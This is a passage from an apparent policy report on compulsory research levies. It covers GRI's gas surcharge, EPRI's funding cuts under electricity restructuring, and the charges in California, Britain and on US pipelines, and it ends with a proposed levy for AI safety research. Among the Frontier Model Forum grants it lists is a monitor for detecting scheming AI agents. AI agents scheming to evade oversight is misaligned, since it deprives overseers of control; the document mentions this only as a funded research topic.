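The timing suggests that competition started the crisis. The surcharge had not risen since 1988, and pipelines had been willing to collect it while customers paid it on top of the full regulated rate. United and ANR both cited competition when they asked to stop collecting it. Other pipelines stayed once they could discount the charge, as one would expect if the cost of discounting was their main complaint.

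Kuehn, however, told the press in 1992 that funding was only half the problem, because some pipelines also doubted that GRI was spending its money efficiently. Most pipelines stayed after 1993, but membership cost them almost nothing by then, so their decision to stay does not show that they had stopped doubting this.

Large industrial customers had opposed parts of GRI's programme since 1987, well before any pipeline left. By the time Wald ruled on their second case in 1991, they had narrowed what the surcharge could fund but had not stopped pipelines from collecting it. Discounting then let many of these customers avoid paying. FERC's 1997 proposal would have made them pay again, so they had a strong reason to prefer a settlement with an end date. Their hostility helps explain why FERC could not replace the old charge, though not why that charge broke down in 1992.

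Plentiful gas also weakened the case for the surcharge. Ronald Edelstein, a GTI official, described how GRI's research had changed when he asked Missouri's regulators to let a utility fund GTI's work (*Direct Testimony of Ronald Edelstein*, 2006). He said GRI at first directed about 75 per cent of its research at increasing the supply of gas and lowering its cost. As a surplus developed in the 1980s, that share fell to about a third, while research on using gas rose from about 20 per cent to about half. GRI was therefore doing more of the work that industrial customers disliked, and the shortage that had justified the charge was over.

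The surplus also strengthened competition, since producers with gas to spare offer better prices to buyers who can switch. This makes the effects of surplus and competition hard to separate in the 1990s. But in 2004, when American producers were warning of insufficient supply, they still opposed paying for GTI. If the surplus had been the main reason for ending the surcharge, support should have returned when gas became scarce again.

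### GTI asks for a new surcharge

GRI and the Institute of Gas Technology, a research body founded in 1941, combined to form GTI on 24 April 2000. The two now had the same officers, boards and members. GRI gave up its own offices, staff and telephone number, and continued to exist mainly as the name on the yearly application to FERC. According to GRI's 2003 filing, GTI's board aimed to make the new organisation self-sustaining by 2005.

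On 1 July 2004, six months before the surcharge was due to end, GTI asked FERC for another one. It wanted to raise $48 million a year for five years through a charge of 0.56 cents per dekatherm. As before, pipelines that discounted their rates could cut this charge before any other. The largest share, $19 million, would pay for research to make local gas networks safer, more reliable and cheaper to run. Another $11 million would pay for research on long-distance pipelines.

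GTI expected to collect the charge on 8.3 trillion cubic feet of gas a year, compared with roughly 13.2 trillion for GRI in 1992. The two figures aren't fully comparable because the new charge would apply only on pipelines that supported the application.

The American Gas Association, which represents local distributors, told FERC that the charge would cost a household about 67 cents a year. *GTI debates* (Lorenzetti, 2004) reports that the Department of Transportation also supported GTI. The department had its own five-year plan for pipeline research and needed private money to match federal funds. It warned that the pipeline network was ageing while the industry was spending less on research to keep it sound. Producers replied that GTI had neglected exploration and production, and that voluntary payments and federal grants could fund the research without the charge.

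FERC rejected the application on 18 November 2004, mainly because the parties to the 1998 settlement had promised not to "propose or support" another such surcharge for GRI after 2004. GTI argued that it was a separate organisation and had never signed the settlement. FERC concluded that GTI was GRI under a new name. GTI had managed the research, chosen the projects and received some $200 million in surcharges since 2000, so it could not ignore the conditions attached to that money. GTI also argued that the promise expired at the end of 2004. FERC replied that this reading would make the settlement meaningless, because other parties had accepted seven more years of charges in return for a definite end.

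GTI then argued for shared funding on its merits. Research on efficiency and emissions attracted little private money, it said, because consumers received most of the benefit and the developer could rarely capture it. A single pipeline or distributor would not profit from funding a technology with broad benefits, so the industry had to fund it together. Hogan had described this free-rider problem in 1997, when FERC found "little evidence" that the industry would voluntarily pay for enough research.

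FERC now wanted GTI to prove that private funding was inadequate. It pointed out that GTI was already raising about $42 million a year, including $17 million from local distributors. FERC reasoned that the industry and its customers would find a way to pay for joint research if they wanted it, and it saw no reason to override their "consensus in opposition".

That reply was weak. FERC listed about twice as many supporters of GTI as opponents, and the supporters included the trade associations for pipelines and distributors and the national association of state regulators. More importantly, a company might have refused to contribute because the research was poor value or because it could benefit from the research without paying, and FERC did not try to find out which.

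Pipelines had promised only $2 million to $3 million a year. FERC noted that any pipeline could still ask to recover reasonable research costs through its own rates, and that none had applied while a new surcharge remained possible. But a pipeline that applied would face the same problem as United and ANR. It could add research costs to its maximum rate but could not collect them from customers already paying less than the maximum.

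## How electricity restructuring cut contributions to EPRI

EPRI had no federal surcharge, so its members could simply pay less. Between 1994 and 1996 they cut their yearly contributions by nearly 30 per cent, from $424 million to $300 million in 1995 prices, according to GAO, which also found that utilities were cutting research of all kinds.

At the time, utilities still had a monopoly over most of their retail customers. Congress had encouraged competition among wholesale power producers in 1992, and in April 1996 FERC's Order 888 required utilities to carry other producers' power at the same cost as their own. But as late as March 1998, GAO told Congress that retail customers were only beginning to choose their suppliers. EPRI's members were mostly reacting to competition they expected.

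### What GAO found

The House science committee had asked GAO how and why funding for electricity research had changed. For its first report, *Federal Research* (1996), GAO contacted research managers at 80 utilities, used financial data from FERC and reviewed 11 large state programmes. Its 1998 testimony updated the federal figures, but the utility figures still ended in 1996.

| Source of research money (1995 prices) | Earlier year | 1996 | Change |
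|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Investor-owned utilities | $708 million (1993) | $476 million | −33% |
| Contributions to EPRI | $424 million (1994) | $300 million | −29% |
| Eleven state programmes | $83 million (1993) | $58 million | −30% |

The utility and EPRI figures overlap, because utilities count their EPRI dues as research spending. GAO published its report in August 1996, so the 1996 figures must be partly forecasts. GAO warned that spending was becoming harder to measure, because companies now treated information about their research as proprietary.

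Twelve of the 80 companies left EPRI between 1994 and 1996. Most of the others stayed and paid less. If the 12 had paid an average share of the contributions, their departure would account for about half of EPRI's loss, and the remaining members would have cut their payments by about 17 per cent. EPRI was already letting members choose what to fund, so a company could save money without leaving.

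Of the 80 managers, 38 predicted further cuts at their companies and only two predicted increases. The other 40 were unsure, expected little change or did not answer.

Fleishman gives more details from the full report in *Electric Utilities Making Major Cuts in R&D Spending*. In 1992 the national association of state commissioners recommended that utilities spend 1 per cent of their revenue on research. Only six of the 112 investor-owned utilities met that target in 1993, and all six then made substantial cuts. By 1994 average spending was 0.3 per cent of revenue. The association's support in 1971 had helped to create EPRI, but its 1992 recommendation did little to protect research as utilities prepared to compete.

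Many utilities also moved money from joint and long-term projects to proprietary work with a quick return. Projects on advanced gas turbines, coal gasification and fuel cells lost support, partly because some utilities now expected to sell their power plants and focus on delivering power, so they had little reason to fund better plants.

### Did EPRI lose 71 per cent of its budget?

Cohen and Sanyal's 2005 economics working paper, *Deregulation, Restructuring and Changing R&D Paradigms in the US Electric Utility Industry*, gives a much larger figure for EPRI's loss, a 71 per cent drop in its budget. The paper cites GAO's 1996 report as one of its sources.

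This is almost certainly a mistake. EPRI received $424 million in 1994 and $300 million, or 71 per cent of that amount, in 1996, so Cohen and Sanyal seem to have reported the share that remained as the share that was lost. A 71 per cent cut would have left EPRI with $123 million. In the same paragraph, they dated the 33 per cent fall in utility spending reported by GAO to 1993–1998 instead of 1993–1996. Neither mistake affects their statistical results, which do not use these figures.

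EPRI's membership income may since have fallen by about that much, but over three decades. Its membership revenue of $244.4 million in 2025 was worth roughly $116 million in 1995 dollars, 73 per cent less than members contributed in 1994. The comparison is rough because EPRI may now count as supplemental funding some kinds of payment that it counted as membership contributions in 1994.

### Utilities cut research before competition arrived

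GAO reported the reasons managers gave. Linda Cohen and Paroma Sanyal tested the effect of restructuring statistically, using the yearly accounts that investor-owned utilities file with FERC. These utilities did about 90 per cent of the research by power producers. Because states restructured at different speeds, Cohen and Sanyal could compare utilities that faced different degrees of competition in the same year.

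Sanyal and Cohen's 2005 paper covers about 190 utilities from 1989 to 1997. The published version, *Powering Progress* (2009), covers 1990 to 2000 and reaches a different conclusion about competition.

The 2005 paper uses a model with two steps. The economists first estimated whether a utility would do any research at all. About a quarter of the entries were zero, often for a good reason. Some utilities, for example, left research to their parent company. For the utilities that did some research, they then estimated how much, using an equation that in simplified form is:

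ln(R) = a + b₁S + b₂P + b₃C + company characteristics + year effects + error

R is research spending, and S is the stage of restructuring in the utility's state: 0 for no activity, 1 for an investigation or pending decision, 2 for an order to introduce retail competition, and 3 for a law. P is the probability that the state would restructure, and C is the percentage of customers who could choose a supplier. The full equation also corrects for the first step, because utilities that do research differ from those that do none.

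Cohen and Sanyal could not observe what managers expected, so they estimated P from what was known about each state in 1993. The main predictors included electricity prices, the share of city-owned power companies and the strength of industrial customers. Businesses that pay high prices for power have good reason to want another supplier.

| Change, with the other factors held constant | Coefficient | Effect on research spending |
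|---|---:|---:|
| Restructuring goes from impossible to certain | −0.494 | −39% |
| The state advances by one stage | 0.315 | +37% |
| Another 10 per cent of customers can choose | 0.004 per percentage point | +4% |

The percentages here are calculated from the coefficients. Cohen and Sanyal give much smaller percentages in their text, such as 0.32 per cent for advancing a stage, but their dollar examples show an effect about a hundred times larger.

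The estimated effect of expecting competition is large but imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval running from a fall of about 65 per cent to a rise of about 5 per cent. In a simpler comparison in the same paper, research fell about 18 per cent further after 1992 in states that had at least begun to consider restructuring than in other states, though this estimate is also uncertain.

Cohen and Sanyal thought uncertainty about how the new market would work might explain the early cuts. For example, some gas plants use fuel very efficiently, while others can adjust their output quickly. A company cannot tell which kind will be more profitable until it knows the market's rules, so it may delay both the investment and the related research. Uncertainty could also increase research, because a company might study both kinds of plant so that it could build either.

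In 2005, Sanyal and Cohen concluded that the decline might be temporary. Taken literally, their estimates imply that a utility in a state with a restructuring law would spend over 50 per cent more on research than one in a state with no prospect of restructuring. Their published study, with data up to 2000, does not support that conclusion. It again found that utilities cut research when restructuring was in its earliest stages or merely expected. Spending recovered somewhat once the new rules became clear, then fell again after states passed their laws. The study also found that competition reduced research, whereas the 2005 estimates had shown an increase. It estimated that research fell by 78.6 per cent overall after restructuring.

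That estimate may count some research as cut when it had only moved to other companies. In 2005 the economists left out figures after 1997 because large research spenders such as Southern California Edison were selling their power plants and creating separate companies to do most of their research. These companies did not have to file accounts with FERC, so their research disappeared from the data. Unless the later study corrected for this, it overstates the fall.

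### What the comparison between states can separate

The year effects in the equation remove anything that affected all utilities at once, such as a national change in fuel prices or any effect the 1992 law had on every utility. The model therefore measures differences between states better than it measures the total effect of competition.

States with high electricity prices were more likely to restructure, and utilities with high prices may have been under pressure to cut costs anyway. Because the economists used prices to estimate how likely restructuring was, they could not fully separate the effect of this pressure from the effect of the fear of competition. They also had few unaffected utilities for comparison, since by 1997 all but seven states had at least begun to investigate restructuring.

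The 2005 model's biggest limitation for studying EPRI is that it uses each utility's total research spending, which does not separate cuts to a company's own laboratory from cuts to its EPRI contribution. The model also cannot explain why an expected change in the market led managers to spend less.

### Three reasons to pay EPRI less

Utilities had at least three reasons to cut their contributions: they might no longer recover the money from customers, the research might help their rivals, and they wanted to cut costs in general.

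Cohen and Sanyal described research as "essentially costless and riskless" for a regulated utility with cost recovery. The prospect of losing cost recovery could have contributed to the cuts, because a project that began in 1995 might need money until 2000 and produce results after that. An immediate loss cannot explain most of the cuts, since most utilities could still ask a commission to approve their dues in 1996.

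Other evidence suggests that regulators' support mattered. Cohen and Sanyal found that utilities were more likely to do research in states whose commissions had a record of reform. Uncertainty over cost recovery continued after the 1990s. In 2021 the National Academies reported that where the industry's structure was changing quickly, utilities had often become wary about whether they could recover research costs.

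By 1995, worry about rivals was already affecting co-operation. Electric Light and Power's *R & D increases electricity markets* (1995) reported that companies feared revealing sensitive information that competitors could exploit. According to Fleishman's summary, utilities also worried that rivals would free ride on joint research.

Ric Rudman, EPRI's chief operating officer, thought competitors could still collaborate on research. In an interview with EPRI Journal (1997), he said that the belief that they cannot was strongest in regulated industries about to be deregulated. He pointed to Kodak, Fuji, Nikon, Canon and Minolta, which had developed a new photographic system together and then sold competing products based on it. EPRI was also offering "tailored" projects, which gave sponsors exclusive use of the results for three years before other members funding that area of research received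 them.

Rudman was promoting EPRI's services, and his example fits only some of its research. Camera and film companies gain from a common system because each company's film has to fit the others' cameras, but a power company gains much less from helping a rival run its boilers more cheaply. Electric Light and Power argued more narrowly that all suppliers would benefit from joint research that created new uses for electricity.

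The managers who spoke to GAO gave cost cutting as their main reason. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Utility R&D* (1995) warned that departments unable to show what they added to profits risked large cuts, and that research was especially vulnerable because its benefits were slow and hard to measure. Consolidated Edison had been checking since 1985 how much EPRI technology it used and what that was worth. Rudman said members facing turbulent markets were likely to tell EPRI, "if I'm still around in a few years to compete, we'll talk".

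There is also some evidence in the 2005 study that cost cutting played a part. Utilities with a merger pending were less likely to do any research. A merger encourages managers to postpone spending they can do without, but it does not by itself stop a company from recovering its dues or give it more rivals.

Many utilities cut pooled research more sharply than their own projects. Contributions to EPRI fell by about 16 per cent a year from 1994 to 1996, compared with about 12 per cent a year for all utility research from 1993 to 1996. A company that only wanted to save money should have cut its own projects first. In the earlier example of ten firms, each one pays only 1 for the results of a pooled project costing 10.

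This difference is small, and the periods are not the same. Dues may also have been easier to cut than in-house research, because a utility could reduce them without dismissing staff. Still, the difference and the move to proprietary work together suggest that pressure to cut costs largely determined how much research utilities gave up, while rivalry helped determine which research. The compulsory charge that some managers suggested would have dealt with free riding but would not have made companies more willing to share useful results with a competitor.

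Restructuring was probably not the only cause. Dooley (1999), in *Energy R&D in the United States*, also blamed lower energy prices. Private spending on energy research had peaked in 1980, long before Congress opened wholesale electricity markets, and by one estimate it fell 42 per cent after inflation between 1985 and 1995. But private research spending across the economy rose 34 per cent between 1990 and 1997, so American companies in general were not cutting back on research.

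### Was the lost research worth having?

Lower spending is a loss only if the research was worth its cost. Utilities sometimes did research to please regulators. Cohen and Sanyal pointed out that if commissions had been demanding too much research, or the wrong kind, a cut might not harm society. In the 1980s, EPRI had worried about how few of its results came into wide use in some fields.

*Unleashing Innovation in Electricity Generation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, goes further, arguing that monopolies had no incentive to use better technology that already existed, and so burned twice as much fuel as they needed to. On this view, the industry needed competition more than bigger research budgets. This is a reasonable criticism of how slowly utilities adopted new equipment, but it is less relevant to where the next generation of equipment would come from, or who would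 pay for research that benefited the public without making anyone a profit.

In *Deregulation and R&D in Network Industries*, Jamasb and Pollitt (2005) charted EPRI's research from 1993 to 2003 as part of a marked decline in American utilities' research spending. They thought some of the decline in private research might be a gain in efficiency, and reported that utilities and equipment makers seemed to be getting more innovation from each dollar. But research spending had fallen much faster than the industry's other costs, which might mean that the market was failing to provide enough research. They could not say whether spending was now too low or had been too high before. They were most concerned about basic research, because radically new technology may depend on it decades later.

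GAO told Congress that the economic effects of the cuts were unclear because the benefits of research are hard to measure.

None of these studies counted safety research separately. The nearest evidence concerns environmental research, which, like safety research, benefits people who do not pay for it. In *Powering a Green Progress*, Sanyal (2004) estimated that utilities cut environmental research by 1.1 per cent for every 1 per cent increase in overall market competition. Her data covered 1989 to 1997, before competition for retail customers became widespread.

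### Equipment makers did not fill the gap

Equipment makers, which had always done most of the industry's innovation, did not make up for the loss by taking over the research. According to the National Academies, they could afford to innovate because they knew that their main customers would buy better equipment and that regulators would usually let those customers recover the cost. Restructuring therefore threatened the equipment makers' research too.

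Sanyal and Ghosh (2013), in *Product Market Competition and Upstream Innovation*, used patents to measure what happened to these suppliers in the United States. They divided the change into three parts:

| Effect of restructuring | Change in suppliers' innovation |
|---|---:|
| More competition among the utilities that bought equipment | −18.3% |
| Change in how much of an invention's value suppliers could keep | +19.6% |
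| Other effects of restructuring | −20.6% |
| Total | −19.3% |

The suppliers' patents also became less valuable, by the economists' measures of quality, and less widely applicable. Companies can innovate without patenting, so the patent total may miss some of what the suppliers did, but there is no sign in it that they were making up for the utilities' cuts.

In Europe, by contrast, electricity research and patenting increased after deregulation, according to *R&D, Patenting and Market Regulation*, a study of 16 countries from 1990 to 2009 by Cambini, Caviggioli and Scellato. Its figures cover whole countries, so they can include money and inventions from governments and other industries. The study shows that a country can open its electricity market and still increase its research, but not that utilities would pay for it. In the United States, both utilities and their suppliers were doing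 less research.

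## Research charges that survived competition

When competition arrived, utilities could cut their EPRI dues, and pipelines could discount GRI's surcharge or leave the institute. Some other research charges have lasted because companies and customers have fewer ways to avoid them. Californians pay one on the electricity their utility delivers, British households pay for research through their network charges, and American pipeline operators pay a fee on every mile of pipe.

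### Charging for the wires

If the owner of the wires collects the research charge, customers can't avoid it by switching supplier. Some utility managers suggested a national version in 1996, which GAO described as a small charge on all electricity entering a transmission grid, whether the power stayed in one state or crossed into another.

Suppose two suppliers can each sell power for 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, and shared research costs another 0.05 cents. If only one supplier contributes, it must charge 5.05 cents or accept a lower profit. If the network company instead adds the 0.05 cents to its delivery charge, both suppliers' customers pay it, and neither supplier gains by refusing to contribute. Suppliers can still cut their own prices to win customers without reducing the money for research.

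Many of the managers disliked the idea of any new charge on electricity, but they told GAO that this one would be fairer than the existing system, in which some utilities and independent power producers paid nothing.

GRI also collected its money through a network, but many of its pipelines had competitors. A network charge is hard to avoid only where customers have no other network to use. Even then, a household with solar panels buys less power from the grid and so pays less towards the research. AI developers share no such network, so a levy on them would have to be collected at a different point.

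### Morgan and Tierney's national plan

Morgan and Tierney wanted Congress to go further than a wires charge. Under their 1998 proposal in Issues in Science and Technology, every company that sold or delivered electricity or gas would have to invest a minimum amount in basic technology research. They included both sellers and carriers so that the requirement would not favour either. A charge of 0.033 cents per kilowatt-hour, less than half a per cent of the average price of electricity, would raise about $1 billion a year:

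$1 billion ÷ $0.00033 per kilowatt-hour = about 3 trillion kilowatt-hours

A household using 10,000 kilowatt-hours a year would pay $3.30.

Each company would choose where its money went. It could support EPRI, GRI or a new body that funded universities and non-profit laboratories. A company that did not want to choose could pay into a fund for research programmes at the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the Environmental Protection Agency. The president would appoint a board of technical experts from many fields to set the criteria for eligible research and oversee the programme. An existing agency would supply the board's staff.

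This resembles EPRI's menu, except that a company could not save money by choosing less. It could still pick the eligible programme closest to its own business, so the plan relied on the board to keep short-term projects off the list. Companies would also have had a reason to call their applied work basic research. Morgan and Tierney expected that some auditing would be needed and suggested learning from the tax authorities.

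President Clinton proposed a different plan, which included a wires charge of up to 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour to match money from states that set up their own charges. The resulting $3 billion a year would have paid for help for poorer customers, energy efficiency, consumer education and demonstrations of new technology. The plan did not mention basic research.

State regulators urged Congress in 1997 to consider a national charge, but Congress never enacted one. FERC's proposal that year for a compulsory gas charge also failed. That left the states to act separately. Massachusetts, for example, adopted a charge for renewable energy that began at 0.075 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1998. This was more than twice Morgan and Tierney's rate, but only some of the money was for research.

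### Three charges compared

| | California's Electric Program Investment Charge | Britain's network innovation funding | US pipeline safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy base | Electricity delivered by three large utilities | Regulated charges for using the networks | Miles of pipe, and storage capacity for liquefied gas |
| Rate | Roughly 0.1 cents per kilowatt-hour | No separate rate | $462.87 per mile of gas pipe, $147.96 per mile of oil and other liquid pipe |
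| Yearly research money | $185 million | About £152 million on average | $12.5 million |
| Administrator | State energy commission (80%) and utilities (20%) | Network companies and the regulator | Federal pipeline safety agency |
| Status in 2026 | Runs to the end of 2030 | Runs to March 2031 | Congress sets the budget each year |

The California rate is an estimate that assumes the three utilities deliver about 180 billion kilowatt-hours a year. The pipeline fees are for 2025 and pay for inspectors and other safety work as well as research.

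### California's charge outlives its law

California opened its electricity market to competition in 1996. Lawmakers expected utilities to cut research, so the same law created a "public goods charge" on customers' bills. At least $62.5 million a year went to the California Energy Commission for public-interest research, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2011). Larger sums went to other programmes, such as energy efficiency. Customers in the same class all paid the same rate per kilowatt-hour, according to the California Public Utilities Commission's *System Benefits Charge (or Public Goods Charge) Purpose and History*.

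The new charge partly replaced an older source of research money. California's utilities had previously recovered their own research costs through rates, which helped fund EPRI. The utilities commission stopped most utilities from doing this because it thought the practice would give them an unfair advantage over new competitors.

By 2011 the programme had spent nearly $700 million. The Legislative Analyst's Office was not convinced that customers had received much in return. The energy commission had estimated savings in the billions, but it credited the programme with all the savings from the state's building and appliance standards, some of which dated from the 1970s, long before the programme existed. The office also questioned how projects on bird distribution and salmon habitat would help electricity customers. It still thought California should fund energy research, but with a narrower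 focus, regular evaluations and a fixed end date.

The charge was due to expire, and the legislative session ended in September 2011 without a renewal. Governor Jerry Brown then asked the utilities commission to use its own authority to keep the programmes going. *Legislature drops surcharge for energy research*, a news report from that year, put the cost at $1 to $2 a month for an average household and the revenue for all purposes at about $400 million a year.

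The California Public Utilities Commission responded by creating the Electric Program Investment Charge (EPIC) for research and renewable energy. Southern California Edison challenged it in court. The 2014 ruling in *Southern California Edison Co. v. Public Utilities Commission* records the commission's defence that EPIC was a new charge for a different programme and that much of its authority for the charge was older than the public goods charge. EPIC survived, and the commission's *Decision Adopting Electric Program Investment Charge Strategic Objectives* (February 2026) let the utilities keep collecting $185 million a year through 2030.

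Customers would hardly notice a small increase in the charge. In August 2026 PG&E, one of the three utilities, asked the commission to approve its new research plan (*Application for Approval of 2026–2030 Electric Program Investment Charge Investment Plan*, 2026). PG&E told customers that average rates would rise by 0.003 cents per kilowatt-hour, or 0.01 per cent (*Notice of Pacific Gas and Electric Company's Rate Change Request*, 2026).

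California law includes public and employee safety among the aims of utility research. The energy commission's *2026–2030 Electric Program Investment Charge Proposed Investment Plan* (Ng, 2026) covers the safety of battery storage and the risk that power lines will start wildfires, along with much work on electric vehicles and buildings. But the law also requires the utilities commission to minimise spending on projects with a "low probability for success". Unlike FERC's test for GRI, this rule makes risky projects harder to justify, even when success would be very valuable.

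Nobody has yet shown convincingly what EPIC has achieved. A 2024 evaluation left some of the utilities commission's questions unanswered because the energy commission kept much of its project information in a separate database. Ng reports that EPIC gave $1.5 billion to projects that later attracted $19.8 billion from private investors, but some of those projects would probably have attracted investors anyway. The utilities commission has ordered another evaluation for 2028, in time to help it decide whether to continue EPIC after 2030.

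California also has a separate charge for gas research, with no end date. It raised $24 million in both 2011 and 2025, according to *Highlights from 10 Years of Research and Development* (Ng 2025), which is a cut of about 30 per cent after inflation. EPIC's administrators, by contrast, can ask for increases in line with inflation.

### Britain: use it or lose it

British households have been able to choose their energy supplier since the late 1990s, so Britain is a good test of whether research funding can survive retail competition. The regulator, Ofgem, limits what the network monopolies can charge. Its *RIIO-3 Final Determinations Overview Document* (2025) sets those limits for gas networks and long-distance electricity lines for five years from April 2026. Local electricity networks have a separate price control.

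The limits include £258.5 million for the Network Innovation Allowance, which pays for early-stage research that each company chooses. The companies had asked for £328.6 million. A British network company must use its allowance for innovation or lose it, so unlike an American utility that cut its EPRI dues, it gains nothing by leaving the money unspent. It may, however, be tempted to spend the money on projects of little value.

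Ofgem tries to prevent this by asking companies to justify their allowances and report what the projects achieve. SGN, a gas network, requested £30.7 million. Ofgem provisionally allowed £6.2 million, then raised that to £24.3 million after the companies supplied more evidence. Companies complained that closer oversight could slow their research, but consumer groups had wanted better reporting.

Ofgem also runs the Strategic Innovation Fund, a competition for about £500 million over the same five years. Independent experts assess the proposals and Ofgem makes the final decision. Companies and their partners normally contribute 10 per cent of a project's cost. Ofgem can waive this for very risky projects whose benefits go largely to people outside the network companies, and can ask for more when a project is safer or likely to make money. A fixed share, like the one industrial gas users had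 wanted for GRI's field tests, can exclude good projects that no company would profit from as well as bad ones. Ofgem reduces that risk by varying the share.

Outsiders can now propose research that would help consumers but not the networks. Ofgem will help them look for a network company to work with, but no company has to agree. This makes the arrangement less suitable for safety research that mainly protects the public.

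Ofgem can also rule out whole subjects because it controls the money. It barred companies from using the innovation allowance for hydrogen heating or carbon capture, because the future of gas was uncertain and customers had already paid for a lot of this research. Eight respondents to its consultation objected, and five that were not network companies supported the decision. Ofgem said it could reconsider if government policy changed.

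### A fee on miles of pipe

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the US Department of Transportation, funds research on how to detect cracks, corrosion and leaks, repair pipes, and prevent damage from digging. Most of the money comes from fees on pipeline operators, and some comes from a federal oil spill fund, according to PHMSA's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2026* (2025).

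An operator's fee depends on its miles of pipe or, for liquefied natural gas, its storage capacity. The rates and mileage in PHMSA's *Operator User Fee Assessment Information* (2025) imply that gas transmission companies owed about $138 million for 2025 and liquid pipeline companies about $33 million. Research received about 6 per cent of PHMSA's pipeline safety budget. If the same share of each fee goes to research, a gas transmission company pays about $27 a mile for it.

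This design avoids several of the problems that ended GRI's surcharge. An operator owes the same amount regardless of how much gas it carries or what discounts it gives, and it can't resign to avoid the fee. Intrastate pipelines and companies that carry oil also pay. A pipeline with many price-sensitive customers may still have to take the fee out of its profits, but its pipeline competitors pay the same fee per mile.

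Local gas distributors don't pay the fee, however. *Senate Report 119-102* says PHMSA oversees 3.3 million miles of pipeline, and the fee applies to about 525,000 of them. Most of the rest are the smaller pipes that bring gas to homes and businesses. Their owners can use much of PHMSA's research without contributing to it.

To set research priorities, PHMSA holds a forum with industry and researchers every two years, takes suggestions from the public and reviews accident data. Congress can overrule those priorities. For 2026, PHMSA asked to cut research on liquefied gas from $6 million to $2 million and spend $3 million on detecting threats and defects in pipes. It planned to concentrate on corrosion, material failure and equipment failure, which cause 61 per cent of pipeline incidents. Congress instead provided $5 million for liquefied gas and $1 million for detecting defects.

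The total stayed at $12.5 million, and PHMSA has requested $14.5 million for 2027. It reports that since 2002 its research has led to 35 commercial technologies, 39 patents and 535 articles and conference papers. A year earlier, it reported 22 patents and 421 papers but the same number of technologies. It may have changed how it counts, so these figures are not a reliable measure of whether the programme is improving.

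In 2026 Congress was also considering bills to renew PHMSA's pipeline safety programmes for the first time in years. The Senate Commerce Committee's *PIPELINE Safety Act Section by Section* (2026) describes a bill that would authorise $222 million in user fees for 2026, rising to $248.4 million for 2030. In the House, the *Pipeline Safety Authorization Act of 2026* (2026) was still at the amendment stage in July. The research has continued in the meantime because Congress funds it through the yearly budget.

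### What replaced GRI

Local gas distributors now pay for some of their safety research through Operations Technology Development (OTD), a non-profit they set up in 2003 as GRI's surcharge was ending. GTI manages OTD's programme and does much of the research.

| Year | Members | Yearly dues |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2005 | 14 | – |
| 2012 | 23 | over $8 million |
| 2021 | 28 | $12 million |

These figures come from presentations by Snedic (2005, *Operations Technology Development*), Droessler (2012, *Operations Technology Development (OTD) Roadmapping Activities*) and Adamo (2021, *Operations Technology Development (OTD) Overview*). OTD has grown steadily, but its 2021 dues were only 6 per cent of GRI's 1992 budget, even before adjusting for inflation. In 2004 GTI wanted $19 million a year for research on local gas networks alone.

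OTD's members pay 50 cents a year per customer meter, with total dues of between $150,000 and $750,000. If $750,000 is a maximum, a company with 3 million meters pays only 25 cents per meter. Each company puts its dues towards the projects it prefers, but every member can see the results of every project. Members can therefore free ride on the projects others choose, though they can't reduce their dues by doing so. At EPRI, members usually have to pay for a programme to receive its results.

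The work is practical. In 2022, Columbia Gas supported projects including guidelines for checking the quality of suppliers' materials and a cybersecurity programme for which the Department of Homeland Security paid half the cost. Gas companies have good reason to fund this kind of safety research because they would use the results themselves.

A similar organisation, Utilization Technology Development (UTD), works on appliances and other equipment that burn gas. Its twelve members serve more than 20 million customers, according to the APGA Research Foundation's *Utilization Technology Development*. The foundation, which represents city-owned gas utilities, is one of the members. UTD concentrates on near-term applied research and on getting products into use. FERC thought as early as 1997 that voluntary payments would suit some of this work.

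These programmes are voluntary for companies but not always for their customers. In Kentucky, Atmos Energy collects research money under a state-approved tariff and uses it for both OTD and UTD. GTI has had to replace a single federal approval with many state ones. By the time Edelstein testified in Missouri in 2006, he had already testified in Georgia, Virginia, Kansas, Massachusetts, Tennessee and Michigan. GTI Energy still offers its staff as expert witnesses in rate cases, whereas EPRI avoids this kind of work.

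### Local projects, short deadlines and diverted money

Morgan and Tierney predicted that state charges would split research into too many small programmes. They expected politicians to want the money spent in their own states, which would make it hard to build up a few excellent research centres. There is some evidence of this in California, where each city-owned utility ran its own research programme. The Legislative Analyst's Office thought this probably raised administrative costs and risked duplicating research.

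EPIC also deliberately directs money to disadvantaged and low-income communities. Ng reports that projects there received 67 per cent of EPIC's funding for demonstrating and deploying technology. The aim is to help people who might otherwise see little benefit. Choosing locations this way makes sense for testing heat pumps or batteries, but it would be a poor way to choose a laboratory for basic research.

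Short funding periods encourage quick projects. California first approved its public goods charge for only four years, and Morgan and Tierney noted that the state mainly chose research that could show results before the programme came up for review. EPIC and the British allowances now run for five years at a time. That is better than GRI's yearly approvals but still short compared with the 30 years some investments in power equipment needed to pay off.

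Regular renewal lets lawmakers end a programme that isn't working. But California's charge nearly disappeared in 2011 even though the state's analysts had recommended continuing to fund the research. EPIC exists because the regulator had the authority to act without the legislature.

A government that collects money for one purpose may spend it on another. In 2017 Connecticut's legislature moved tens of millions of dollars a year that customers had paid for energy efficiency and clean energy into the state's general budget. That money was not mainly for research, but a state could do the same with a research fund it held. Morgan and Tierney's plan would have reduced the risk by having companies pay most of the money directly to research bodies rather than to the Treasury. Britain's network companies likewise hold their own innovation allowances. The drawback is that a regulator or expert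 board then has to check how private organisations spend money that customers had to pay.

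## How a levy for AI safety research could be built

AI developers already give money to shared safety research, but each company decides how much to give and when to stop. By late 2026 the two main pools had raised roughly $50 million between them. A levy would turn these gifts into a compulsory yearly charge and would require a new law.

### What developers pay for together

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI co-operate on safety. In October 2023 it set up the AI Safety Fund to support independent researchers, with money from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropic donors. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund at more than $10 million but does not break this down by donor.

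The fund has made two rounds of grants. In the second, which the forum announced in December 2025, 11 organisations chosen from more than 100 proposals shared just over $5 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects such as a monitor for detecting when AI agents are scheming and a test of whether AI can find disguised biological threats. The Meridian Institute ran the fund until it announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the forum then took over. The forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent problems, so the fund seems to be spending down a fixed sum rather than drawing on a yearly budget.

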